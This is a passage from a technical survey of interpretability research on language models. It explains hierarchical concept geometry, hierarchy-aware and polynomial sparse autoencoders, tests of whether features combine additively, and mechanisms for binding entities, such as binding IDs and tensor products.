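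A meaningless hierarchy could pass a test of whether the child's offset from its parent is perpendicular to the parent. Suppose all token arrows were perpendicular and of length 1, and a category's arrow were the average of its members' arrows. Let the parent category be {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} and the child be {dog, sandwich, running}. The inner product of child and parent is 3 × ⅓ × ⅙ = ⅙, and the inner product of the parent with itself is 6 × ⅙ × ⅙ = ⅙. The difference is zero, so the child's offset is exactly perpendicular to the parent simply because the parent's list contains the child's.

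Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. If the parent is a randomly chosen concept, the cosine is far from zero, so high dimension can't be the whole explanation. Shuffling the token arrows among the words does preserve the perpendicular offsets, as the calculation predicts. In the decisive control, Park estimated parent and child from separately drawn 70% samples of their words, so that one list no longer contained the other. The cosine then stayed near zero with the real arrows but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. In the idealised example, it would be about −0.24 for a child half the size of its parent.

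I think this still supports a weaker version of the claim about perpendicular offsets. At every level of the tree, the animal words left out of a sample have much the same direction as those included.

The results for the simplices were weaker. Finding them is hardly evidence for Park's theory, because any handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions forms one. The theory makes the stronger prediction that each category's words gather at its corner of the simplex, but in practice the words are somewhat spread out.

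If the geometry mostly reflects which words resemble each other, the text a model learns from might be enough to produce it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. For a small tree of organisms, they model the association between two words as

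f(s) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235s)

where s is the number of steps between the words in the tree. Each extra step multiplies the association by about 0.29. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", and get 0.17. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart and get 0.014.

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word an arrow based on its neighbours in text, turns such associations into inner products. Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions of variation among the arrows must then follow the tree from the top down, so that a direction separating plants from animals comes before those separating birds from fish. They found this pattern in real word2vec arrows and in Gemma 2B's token arrows, for many trees sampled from WordNet. The formula also reproduces Park's offsets, which come out nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to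 a model, but that this needn't be why it exists. Their proof covers only word2vec, and the match with Gemma is empirical.

All this concerns single tokens at the output layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) instead fit linear maps from a child concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one. This lets them include multi-word pairs such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player".

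### Dictionaries with a tree in them

Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools should look for "animal" and for the offset from "animal" to "mammal". These two separate cleanly, while the full arrows for "animal" and "mammal" overlap a lot. Several new kinds of SAE try to respect hierarchy in similar ways. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with a standard design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents active. All four had about 24,000 latents and read the same layer of GPT2-small, a language model from 2019.

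| Design | Change in training | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | The first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest | Much less splitting and absorption than the standard design | No record of which latent is whose parent; poorer reconstruction than Tree SAE |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Latents enter one at a time, each fitted to what the earlier ones left over | Best reconstruction of all | More splitting and absorption than the standard design; latents harder to interpret |
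| Tree SAE | A latent with a parent can be active only when the parent is | About as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka; better reconstruction; parents on record | Many latents that are never active; some parents and children unrelated |

The Matryoshka design removes the incentive for absorption because the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct inputs by itself. If that part contains the animal latent but not the dog latent, an animal latent that didn't activate on dogs would leave a large reconstruction error.

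Matching pursuit does poorly on absorption. This is surprising because the method looks closest to Park's geometry, since whatever is left after subtracting a latent's contribution is perpendicular to that latent. The earlier example suggests a reason. The method first picks the latent that best matches the activation. For a dog, a latent pointing along a + d has an inner product of 1.41 with the activation, while the animal latent has only 1. The method picks the dog latent, and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing, so it never selects the animal latent.

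Tree SAE lets a latent be active only when its assigned parent is active. This rules out complete absorption between the two, since the dog latent can't be active while its parent, the animal latent, is inactive. Tree SAE also measures the error at each level of the tree, much as Matryoshka SAEs do. Occasionally during training, it moves inactive latents to parents whose activations are still poorly reconstructed. It is slightly worse than Matryoshka at avoiding latents that combine independent attributes, such as "red triangle".

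Cao and colleagues also show how easily the usual test can find a hierarchy that isn't there. The test counts one latent as another's parent if the first is active nearly every time the second is. One of their latents responds to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". By that test, its children include a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent is weakly active on those words. Another latent is active on 20% of all tokens for no apparent reason, so it counts as a parent of many others. Cao and colleagues therefore also require that both latents' directions help to reconstruct the child concept, as judged by a separate probe. Tree SAE had the most pairs that passed both tests, although this is its designers' own comparison on one small model.

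### An index or a rule?

Tree SAE does state one rule, that a child is active only if its parent is. If someone adds a "greyhound" latent under "dog", we know in advance from the rule that the dog latent will be active on every greyhound the new latent detects. But the SAE's designers imposed the rule, so it describes the dictionary and may not describe the network. The rule also provides no information about the greyhound latent's direction. Training still has to find each latent's direction separately, so the tree organizes the list of directions but doesn't replace it.

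Park's geometry is a loose claim about the network. If "dog" is perpendicular to "animal", it can still point anywhere in 2,047 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Nava and Wyart's formula is much more specific. A tree of seven organisms has 21 pairs of words, and the formula approximates the similarity of every pair using the tree and two fitted numbers. This gives a generative account of how the arrows are arranged, though people had to supply the tree, and the formula describes averages from which individual words differ.

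Even an exact rule of this kind would not shorten the catalog much. The rule for coloured shapes saved space because it reused "red" for circles, squares and triangles. In a tree, each offset is used only once, so 1,000 concepts need one arrow for the root and 999 offsets, which is still 1,000 arrows, plus a note of each concept's parent. The rule would save space only if offsets recurred, for example if the same offset led from "dog" to "puppy" and from "cat" to "kitten".

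## Do features combine by simple addition?

If features simply add, a list of them also describes their combinations. Someone with entries for "yellow" and "shovel" could add the two to get the activation for a yellow shovel, and add their effects to predict what the network does with it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this assumption, but their accurate reconstructions are only weak evidence for it, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct almost anything.

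### Learning the pairs instead of the parts

It is easier to check whether an SAE recovers the parts when the parts are known. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained tiny networks on inputs made from four features in two sets of two. Every input had exactly one feature from each set, like a shape that is either red or blue and either a circle or a square. The networks had to compress the four feature values into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. They put the features of one set (say red and blue) at opposite ends of one axis, and those of the other set at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

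Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations. Most latents had directions along the diagonals rather than along the axes, where the four known features lie, so one latent stood for red circle, another for blue square, and so on. Anders and colleagues tried five learning rates and five strengths of the sparsity penalty. A few settings sometimes gave the known features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with latents for pairs. Also penalizing latents with overlapping directions didn't help, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four ends of the axes.

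The sparsity penalty explains the preference for pairs. In the first dataset, the two features in an input always had the same strength, so one diagonal latent costs less than two separate ones, as the "red circle" latent did in the earlier example of coloured shapes. In the second dataset, the two strengths a and b were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so one diagonal latent was no longer enough. For a red circle with a greater than b, an SAE with diagonal latents needs "red circle" at (a + b)/√2 and "red square" at (a − b)/√2. These add up to √2·a. In general, the totals are

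- separate latents: a + b, which averages 1
- pair latents: √2 × (the larger of a and b), which averages 0.94

The pairs are still about 6% cheaper, and the SAEs learned them even more consistently than before.

Readers of the post disputed whether this was a failure. One pointed out that in the first dataset every activation lay exactly on a diagonal, which made the pairs a more natural description than the features the researchers intended. Anders accepted this. Another reader argued that nothing in an SAE's training data identifies the original axes, so nobody should expect the SAE to find them. Anders replied that this could matter more in language models. If an SAE had a separate latent for "the" in each of several contexts, it would be hard to recover a feature for "the" from them.

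In a third experiment, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. More of the SAEs found the known features, but still not reliably, and the penalty can't be the reason. For a lone feature of strength a, the penalty is a with its own latent and √2·a with pair latents. If the network's feature directions are still at right angles, separate latents have the lower average penalty once about 22% of inputs have a single feature. At 75%, the average is 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for pairs. The SAEs that learned pairs had therefore reached a worse solution by their own training objective. One reader of the post had suspected that SAEs this small get stuck during training.

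Two sets of two is also an unusual case, because there are as many pairs as features. In larger sets, the pairs far outnumber the features, and each pair becomes rare. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features there. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical version of this expectation. They imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". A vocabulary of "tree" and "sidewalk" would then have been just as short and more efficient to use.

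Their theorem applies when every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set and the inputs cover every combination of K features at freely varying strengths. Any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must then sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. The toy data of Anders and colleagues don't meet these conditions, because red never occurs with blue and, in the first dataset, the strengths don't vary freely.

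Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Some broad latents disappeared as the dictionaries grew but came back in the largest ones. This is more hopeful for long catalogs than the finding that larger SAEs have more absorption. The theory assumes that features add, so these results support addition only indirectly. They do make it unlikely that most entries in a typical dictionary appear only because of its size.

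### A shovel and a yellow shovel

If latents combine by addition, putting "yellow" in front of "shovel" should activate some new latents and keep the ones for "shovel" active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by comparing sets of active latents.

Bolik and colleagues began with synthetic activations, to make sure that an SAE could pass the test when features really do add. Each activation was a sum of known, nearly perpendicular directions, and each direction was present 20% of the time. After training SAEs on these sums, they presented two features separately and then together, and compared the latents active for the pair with all those active for either feature alone. The overlap scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions, wide SAEs did well, but those with far fewer latents than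 there were features did badly.

The main test used 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, always in the frame "This is a …". It measured how many of the latents active on the bare noun's tokens were inactive on those same tokens in the longer phrase. The models came from four families and had up to 27 billion weights. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents became inactive. With one adjective, the share rose with depth and levelled off at around 50% in later layers. Going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually deactivated the most latents.

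Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations for the lost latents, including interference between the adjective's latents and the noun's. To simulate this interference, they added random combinations of latent directions to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, this could remove a similar share of latents in some early and middle layers, but the losses didn't grow with depth as they had with real adjectives. Absorption is another possible explanation, but the Gemma SAEs, whose Matryoshka design reduces absorption, lost latents much as the other SAEs did.

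Some of the lost latents may have already had their effect at earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. This figure is approximate because it comes from applying an SAE to layers it wasn't trained on. On the noun, most of these latents had readings close to zero, which suggests that their directions had faded from the activation rather than being actively suppressed. Mistral-7B was the exception, with clearly negative readings.

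The loss rates probably overstate the problem. Some SAEs always keep a fixed number of latents active, so any new latent has to replace an old one. Bolik and colleagues note that such SAEs, which include their GPT-2 ones, can't pass the test. Even a perfect dictionary should lose some latents. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after an article, and a latent for that position ought to switch off when an adjective comes in between. This would also help explain why the first adjective matters most. Finally, a barely active latent that drops to zero counts as much as a strong one.

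Even so, the result is a problem for the simplest use of a catalog. Someone who looked up the latents for "yellow" and "shovel" separately would often mispredict which latents are active on "shovel" in "yellow shovel".

### Adding up effects on behaviour

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied the network's output instead. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token. They removed the contributions of some of these latents from the activation, kept everything else, including what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and ran the rest of the network. Then they measured a behaviour, usually the log-odds of the right word over a wrong one.

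Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, used 256 of them to fit a formula and tested it on the other 128. The formula for simple addition is

g(S) ≈ c + (the sum of eᵢ for every latent i in S)

where S is the set of latents kept, g(S) is the measured behaviour, c is a constant and eᵢ is the effect of latent i. The additivity residual, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in g that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add exactly. If SAR₁ is 0.05, individual effects explain 95% of the variance.

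A small residual can hide a noticeable interaction. Suppose the behaviour measures 0 with neither of two latents, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 5 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 3 for both, so the latents reinforce each other by 2. The best additive formula has c = −0.5 and effects of 3 and 2, and predicts −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the unexplained variance is 0.25 out of a total of 3.5, and SAR₁ is only 0.07. The formula fits better than adding the effects measured separately because it uses each latent's average effect over all the combinations.

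The main experiments covered six behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, naming the recipient in a sentence about giving, and comparing numbers. At the main layers, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.08, so individual effects explained 92% to 98.5% of the variance. This is strong evidence that effects combine almost by simple addition in these settings.

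Part of this comes from the choice of layer. Effects would add exactly for any set of directions if the rest of the network were linear, and late layers have less nonlinear computation after them. In the three behaviours that Ma and colleagues followed through the network, the residual at early layers was between 0.11 and 0.28. It usually fell with depth, although for copying in Llama-3.1 8B it was back up to 0.26 at the last layer they sampled. Removing only half of each contribution also made effects more additive in eight of nine settings, as expected, because most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short distance.

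The choice of directions also matters. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that filled the same subspace and had the same total. The SAE's own latents had a lower residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In Mistral-7B, the residuals for verb agreement were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures, but those for comparing numbers were almost equal (0.0646 and 0.0656). Random mixtures are a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show how latents would do against neurons. An SAE's reconstruction accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its latents' effects add.

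Sixteen latents form 120 pairs, and one can add a term for each pair to the formula. Ma and colleagues judged the formulas by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets not used to fit them. Adding the pair terms raised average rank fidelity from 0.978 to 0.996, with an increase in all 18 combinations. Adding the same number of randomly chosen terms for triples did worse, so the improvement didn't come merely from the formula's added length.

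Addition failed much more badly when they added directions to the model, a method called steering. They took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. They measured the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Formula | Variance left unexplained | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
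|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects only | 0.6424 | 0.5874 | 0.1444 |
| With pair terms | 0.3891 | 0.7790 | 0.0606 |

Individual effects explained only about 36% of the variance. Adding pair terms helped a great deal overall, but it increased the ordering error in economics, engineering, law and mathematics. Ordering error measures how often the formula puts two combinations in the wrong order, with more weight on large differences. Some of these increases may be noise, since each subject had only 100 questions. In a smaller run, the residual for individual effects rose from 0.26 with six directions to 0.79 with twenty.

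This experiment differs from the others in several ways, so it's hard to say why addition failed. Directions added at later layers act on a computation that the earlier ones have already changed. Also, an answer becomes correct only when the right option scores higher than all the others, so accuracy might not add even if the log-odds did. But people who steer models usually care about outcomes like accuracy, and for them a list of individual effects would be a poor guide to what several interventions do together.

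### Changing the activation and changing the sentence

Ma and colleagues found that the effects of latents nearly add, while Bolik and colleagues found that sets of active latents don't. Both groups studied some of the same models with SAEs from the same collections, so the choice of models and SAEs doesn't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues kept the sentence fixed, removed latents that were already active and measured the output. Bolik and colleagues changed the sentence and recorded which latents were active, without measuring the output.

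Both results can hold exactly at the same time. Suppose that on "shovel" the latents A, B and C are active and raise the log-odds of the word "dig" by 3, 2 and 1. On "yellow shovel" the active latents are A, D and E, which also raise it by 3, 2 and 1. Adding "yellow" removes two of the noun's three latents, B and C, so the loss rate is 67%. But in each case, removing any subset of the active latents lowers the log-odds by exactly the sum of their individual effects, so SAR₁ is 0 both times.

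The two studies also count different latents. Ma and colleagues used the 16 strongest, whereas Bolik and colleagues counted every active latent. Some of the Gemma SAEs have 60 to 150 active on an average token. If the lost latents are mostly weak, the sets could change a lot while the behaviour hardly changes.

Ma and colleagues also fitted new effects for every prompt, so the fact that effects nearly add within one prompt doesn't mean a latent has the same effect in the next. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and found that it rarely changed the output in one consistent direction. A catalog with one fixed effect per latent would often be wrong, even if effects added perfectly within each prompt.

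Adding up the latents' measured effects works well at late layers for a prompt that has already been run. Predicting how the model will respond to a new combination of familiar words is harder, because that also requires knowing which latents will be active and what each will do in the new context. A generative account would have to predict both.

### Writing interactions into the dictionary

One response is to let the dictionary do more than add. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the part of an SAE that reads latents from an activation but change the part that rebuilds the activation from them:

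x ≈ b + (sum of zᵢaᵢ) + (sum of zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ) + (sum of zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ)

Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i and aᵢ is its usual arrow. The new arrows bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are for pairs and triples of latents, and each contributes only when every latent in its pair or triple is active. Without them, the formula describes an ordinary SAE.

The PolySAE paper uses "Starbucks" as an example. An ordinary SAE can give the name its own latent, which hides its connection to coffee, or it can use "star" and "coffee" latents, whose sum may not point towards the company. PolySAE can keep the two latents and add a third vector for their product.

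A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn an arrow for each. For GPT-2 Small, PolySAE instead gives each latent a profile of 64 numbers. To get the arrow for a pair, it multiplies the two profiles number by number and passes the 64 products through a matrix that all pairs share. Triples work similarly. This increases the size of the SAE by only about 3%. It is also a generative account in miniature, since a shared rule produces millions of pair arrows from a much shorter list. (Koromilas and colleagues relate it to tensor products, an older proposal for binding.)

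The PolySAE paper compares the method with ordinary SAEs on four models with up to about 2 billion weights, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. One test picked the single latent that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it classified new examples. PolySAE raised the average F1 score by about 8 points. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only about 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model.

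PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three, although the differences were small. If the activations contained a lot of structure that a plain sum misses, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The better classification scores suggest instead that the interaction terms change what the single latents learn, perhaps by capturing variation that would otherwise make them less distinct.

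The strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active at once, so the interactions don't simply record which latents occur together. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched a concept that combined their parts. Of these, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9, so only a minority of the tested pairs seem to have a clear combined meaning.

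Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. Adding PolySAE's arrows for "Canada" and "oil" made the model continue a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while an ordinary SAE's arrows gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better on 21 of the 27 concepts. But these experiments added only the two latents' individual arrows and left out the arrow for the pair. The results are evidence that PolySAE learns better single entries, and they show that plain addition can sometimes evoke a combined concept.

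Multiplying latents also doesn't solve the problem of two objects. A red square with a blue circle activates the same four latents as a blue square with a red circle. If each latent is equally strong in both scenes, every product is the same too, so PolySAE reconstructs the same activation for both.

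## How could a network record which feature goes with which?

A plain sum of features can't record which of two shapes is red, and it has the same trouble with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. An extra feature for "perched on" doesn't help, because both scenes contain it:

duck + capybara + perched = capybara + duck + perched

To tell the scenes apart, the network has to treat the animal on top differently from the animal underneath. It could do this in several known ways, some of which would make a catalog of features much longer or leave gaps in it.

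### A matrix for each position

The survey by Wattenberg and Viégas begins with additive matrix binding. The network multiplies each item's vector by a matrix that depends on the item's position, then adds the results:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top and y is the one underneath. For example, let the duck be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B exchange its first two numbers with its last two. Then r is (1, 0, 0, 1) for the duck on the capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the capybara on the duck. A later layer can check whether the duck is on top by taking the inner product of r with A times the duck's vector. The result is 1 when the duck is on top and 0 when the capybara is.

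In a real network, both positions can share the whole space instead of each having its own coordinates. If A and B are random rotations of a space with thousands of dimensions, the rotated arrows are nearly perpendicular to each other. Positions can therefore be in superposition, just as features can, but interference increases because the space holds twice as many arrows.

Attention layers do something similar when they multiply one token's activation by a matrix and add the result to another token's. The similarity is only rough because each matrix passes on a small part of the information, and the outputs of different matrices may overlap.

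The same method can represent a tree. Take one matrix M₁ for left branches and another, M₂, for right branches, and apply them at every level. A tree with the leaves a, b, c and d becomes

r = M₁(M₁a + M₂b) + M₂(M₁c + M₂d) = M₁M₁a + M₁M₂b + M₂M₁c + M₂M₂d

The order of multiplication usually matters for matrices, so M₁M₂ differs from M₂M₁ and each leaf has its own matrix. Another level gives eight leaves, each with its own product of the original two matrices. As with Chomsky's rules, depth has no built-in limit, although interference would limit it in practice.

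### Products and tags

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding by tensor products. Each item, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role it can play. To bind them, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. It then adds up the grids:

s = duck ⊗ top + capybara ⊗ bottom

If "top" is (1, 0) and "bottom" is (0, 1), the first column of s is the duck's vector and the second is the capybara's, so multiplying s by "top" gives the duck's vector. More generally, one can recover every filler exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

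For a fixed role, taking the tensor product is the same as multiplying by a matrix, so tensor products are a special case of matrix binding. They are more compact because each new role needs only a short vector, not a whole matrix.

The difficulty is that binding two vectors of 4,096 numbers each gives a grid of almost 17 million numbers, so a network would have to use short vectors or compress the grid. Even with compression, there can be up to m² different vectors for pairs of m concepts.

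A language model has another option, because it keeps a separate activation for every token. It can leave the items where they are and attach matching tags to those that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call these tags binding IDs. Suppose one sentence places Alice in the capital of France and the next places Bob in the capital of Thailand. The activations for "Alice" and "France" would then share one tag, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" another. To work out where Bob lives, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. In the simplest version, the tag is just another vector in the sum:

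- activation for a name = f(name) + b(k)
- activation for a country = g(country) + c(k)

where k is the number of the pair, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of its tag.

### Echoes in the catalog

Matrix binding would have an odd effect on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Suppose a network represents pairs as z = x + Ay, where x and y are each sums of a few arrows from the same set of m concepts, v₁ to vₘ, chosen independently. Then

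z = (sum of aᵢvᵢ) + (sum of bᵢAvᵢ)

where most of the a's and b's are zero. If A is a random rotation, each Avᵢ is nearly perpendicular to all the v's. The activations therefore look like sparse sums of 2m unrelated features, and a good SAE should find 2m latents. "Duck" gets one latent for the first position and another for the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The two duck latents have different directions and no tendency to be active together, so nothing in the dictionary marks them as the same concept.

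With the eight-leaf tree, a list of features would need 8,000 entries to cover 1,000 concepts. A generative account needs only the 1,000 arrows and one matrix per leaf. If someone finds a latent for "heron" at one leaf, the matrices give its direction at the other seven, even if herons never appeared there in the SAE's training data.

The rule reduces the number of things to understand more than it reduces storage. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, one matrix takes up as much space as 4,096 arrows, so M₁, M₂ and the 1,000 concepts together take up as much as 9,192 arrows, slightly more than the catalog. With 10,000 concepts, the matrices and concepts take up as much space as 18,192 arrows, compared with 80,000 for the catalog.

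Echoes could also mislead people who try to control a model. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each activation, so that toxic content appears along v if the current token is toxic and along Av if the previous one was. Someone trains a probe on words like "the", which are never toxic. The probe learns Av and predicts well. But suppose the toxicity of the next word depends on three times the reading along v plus the reading along Av. When both readings are 1, removing Av removes only a quarter of the effect. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best direction for changing it. They offer echoes as a speculative explanation, but a probe that picks up an incidental correlation would produce the same discrepancy.

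They also warn that a search for features may miss relations. If each pair of concepts has its own direction, a pair like "inspiring architecture" may be too rare for an SAE to learn. Tags could be even harder to find, because a tag has no meaning outside the text it is used in. A network could in principle use new tags for every text, as long as they were far enough apart to distinguish, and then an SAE or a probe would have no consistent direction to detect.

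### Tensor products fitted to trained networks

Researchers first looked for tensor products in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In 2019, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues reported that they could reconstruct these networks' activations from fillers and roles. Zhang and McCoy (2026) extended this to newer models in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

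Researchers trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then fitted a tensor product, followed by a linear map, to the activation that summarises each sequence. The fit explained 94% of the variance. When they replaced the real activation with the fitted one, the second half of the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time.

For language models, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and fitted the activation at the full stop. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in three models with 8 to 20 billion weights, and more than 90% in models designed to summarise a text in one vector. They could build working probes and an SAE from the same fit, without training them separately. They could also use it to predict the effects of patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another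 sentence. The predicted and actual effects had correlations above 0.999.

These fits don't show that a language model uses the same vector for "chef" as subject and as object. The sentences drew on 77 occupations and 5 verbs, which makes 159 pairs of a word and a position. For the patching test, each word had a vector of 128 numbers and each position a vector of 4. That is enough room to give every pair a direction unrelated to all the others, so a list of 159 separate directions could fit the activations equally well. A stricter test is to leave some pairs out of the fit and then predict them. Zhang and McCoy report that this worked, but only in an exploratory experiment.

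In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the whole board from its activations. Those probes needed 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (empty, own piece, opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues replaced these with 64 square vectors, three state vectors and one shared map from the activation to a grid. Their probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 58% as many adjustable numbers.

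That figure somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because only the differences between a square's three scores matter. The linear probes could have used just 128 directions, and the tensor probe is only about 14% smaller than that. But the square vectors contain information that the list of directions doesn't make obvious. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The share was well below that when Lee and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to artificial activations with random directions.

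Lee and colleagues also changed the board in the model's activations, and the model's legal moves changed almost exactly as they should. Ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so this test doesn't favour either description. They say they are not claiming that the model computes tensor products.

### Swapping the tags

The evidence for tags is stronger because researchers have changed the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with LLaMA-30b, a language model with 30 billion weights, and sentences like the ones about Alice and Bob. They averaged the activations of many first countries and of many second countries, then subtracted the first average from the second. The differences between individual countries cancel out in the averages, which leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and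 subtracted it from the second's. If the model relies on tags, it should now place Alice in Thailand and Bob in France.

| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original text. Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

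Tags from one task can also work in another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the original differences, and guessing would give 33%. It was 87% with differences from texts that listed all the names before any of the countries, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with those from a task about short biographies.

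These results partly address the worry that tags might be invisible, because if the model chose new tags for every text, they would have cancelled out in the averages along with the countries. Additive tags would also make a catalog shorter. An SAE could represent 1,000 names and three tags with 1,003 latents, where matrix binding would need 3,000. But the latent for a tag would mean little more than "second pair", and a reader couldn't learn from it that Bob lives in Bangkok, because that fact depends on two tokens having matching tags.

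Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

A text may give more than one fact about a person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) numbers the people and the relations in such texts in order of appearance. If Jose is the second person and "now lives in" is the second relation, his current city, Berlin, belongs in cell (2, 2). In a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough to read off both numbers almost perfectly, and the cells formed a rough grid.

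Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for "Berlin" within this grid. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in its own cell and fell as the activation moved away. Shifting the relation number in the question raised the score of the attribute in the next cell and lowered that of the original answer. Disturbing the activations along these directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. The grid is a generative account in the sense that two short scales specify where every combination of person and relation goes.

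Networks without attention can also learn tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall", using arbitrary tokens in place of words. Swapping the tags reversed the answer every time in a transformer and a network without attention. The success rate fell to 23% when the training data had a vocabulary of only five tokens, and to 44% when each token was always an entity or always an attribute. A network trained on narrow data may therefore solve the same task with a less general mechanism.

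### Longer lists need more than position

Since tags follow the order in which pairs appear, retrieving an answer could be a matter of position: find Bob in the second pair, then fetch the second country. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this idea on longer lists. They used pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
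- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the activation means "second in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it already points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

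All three signals turned up. In lists of 20 groups, position was the main signal at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model often chose a nearby group instead. The other two signals were more precise and made up for this. A pointer to the answer is useful because a transformer's attention only covers earlier text. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't copy "tea" back to "Tim", so it needs another way to find the name when asked "Who loves tea?"

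Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w × (a bell curve centred on the position p) + u (if i is the lexical group) + t (if i is the reflexive group)

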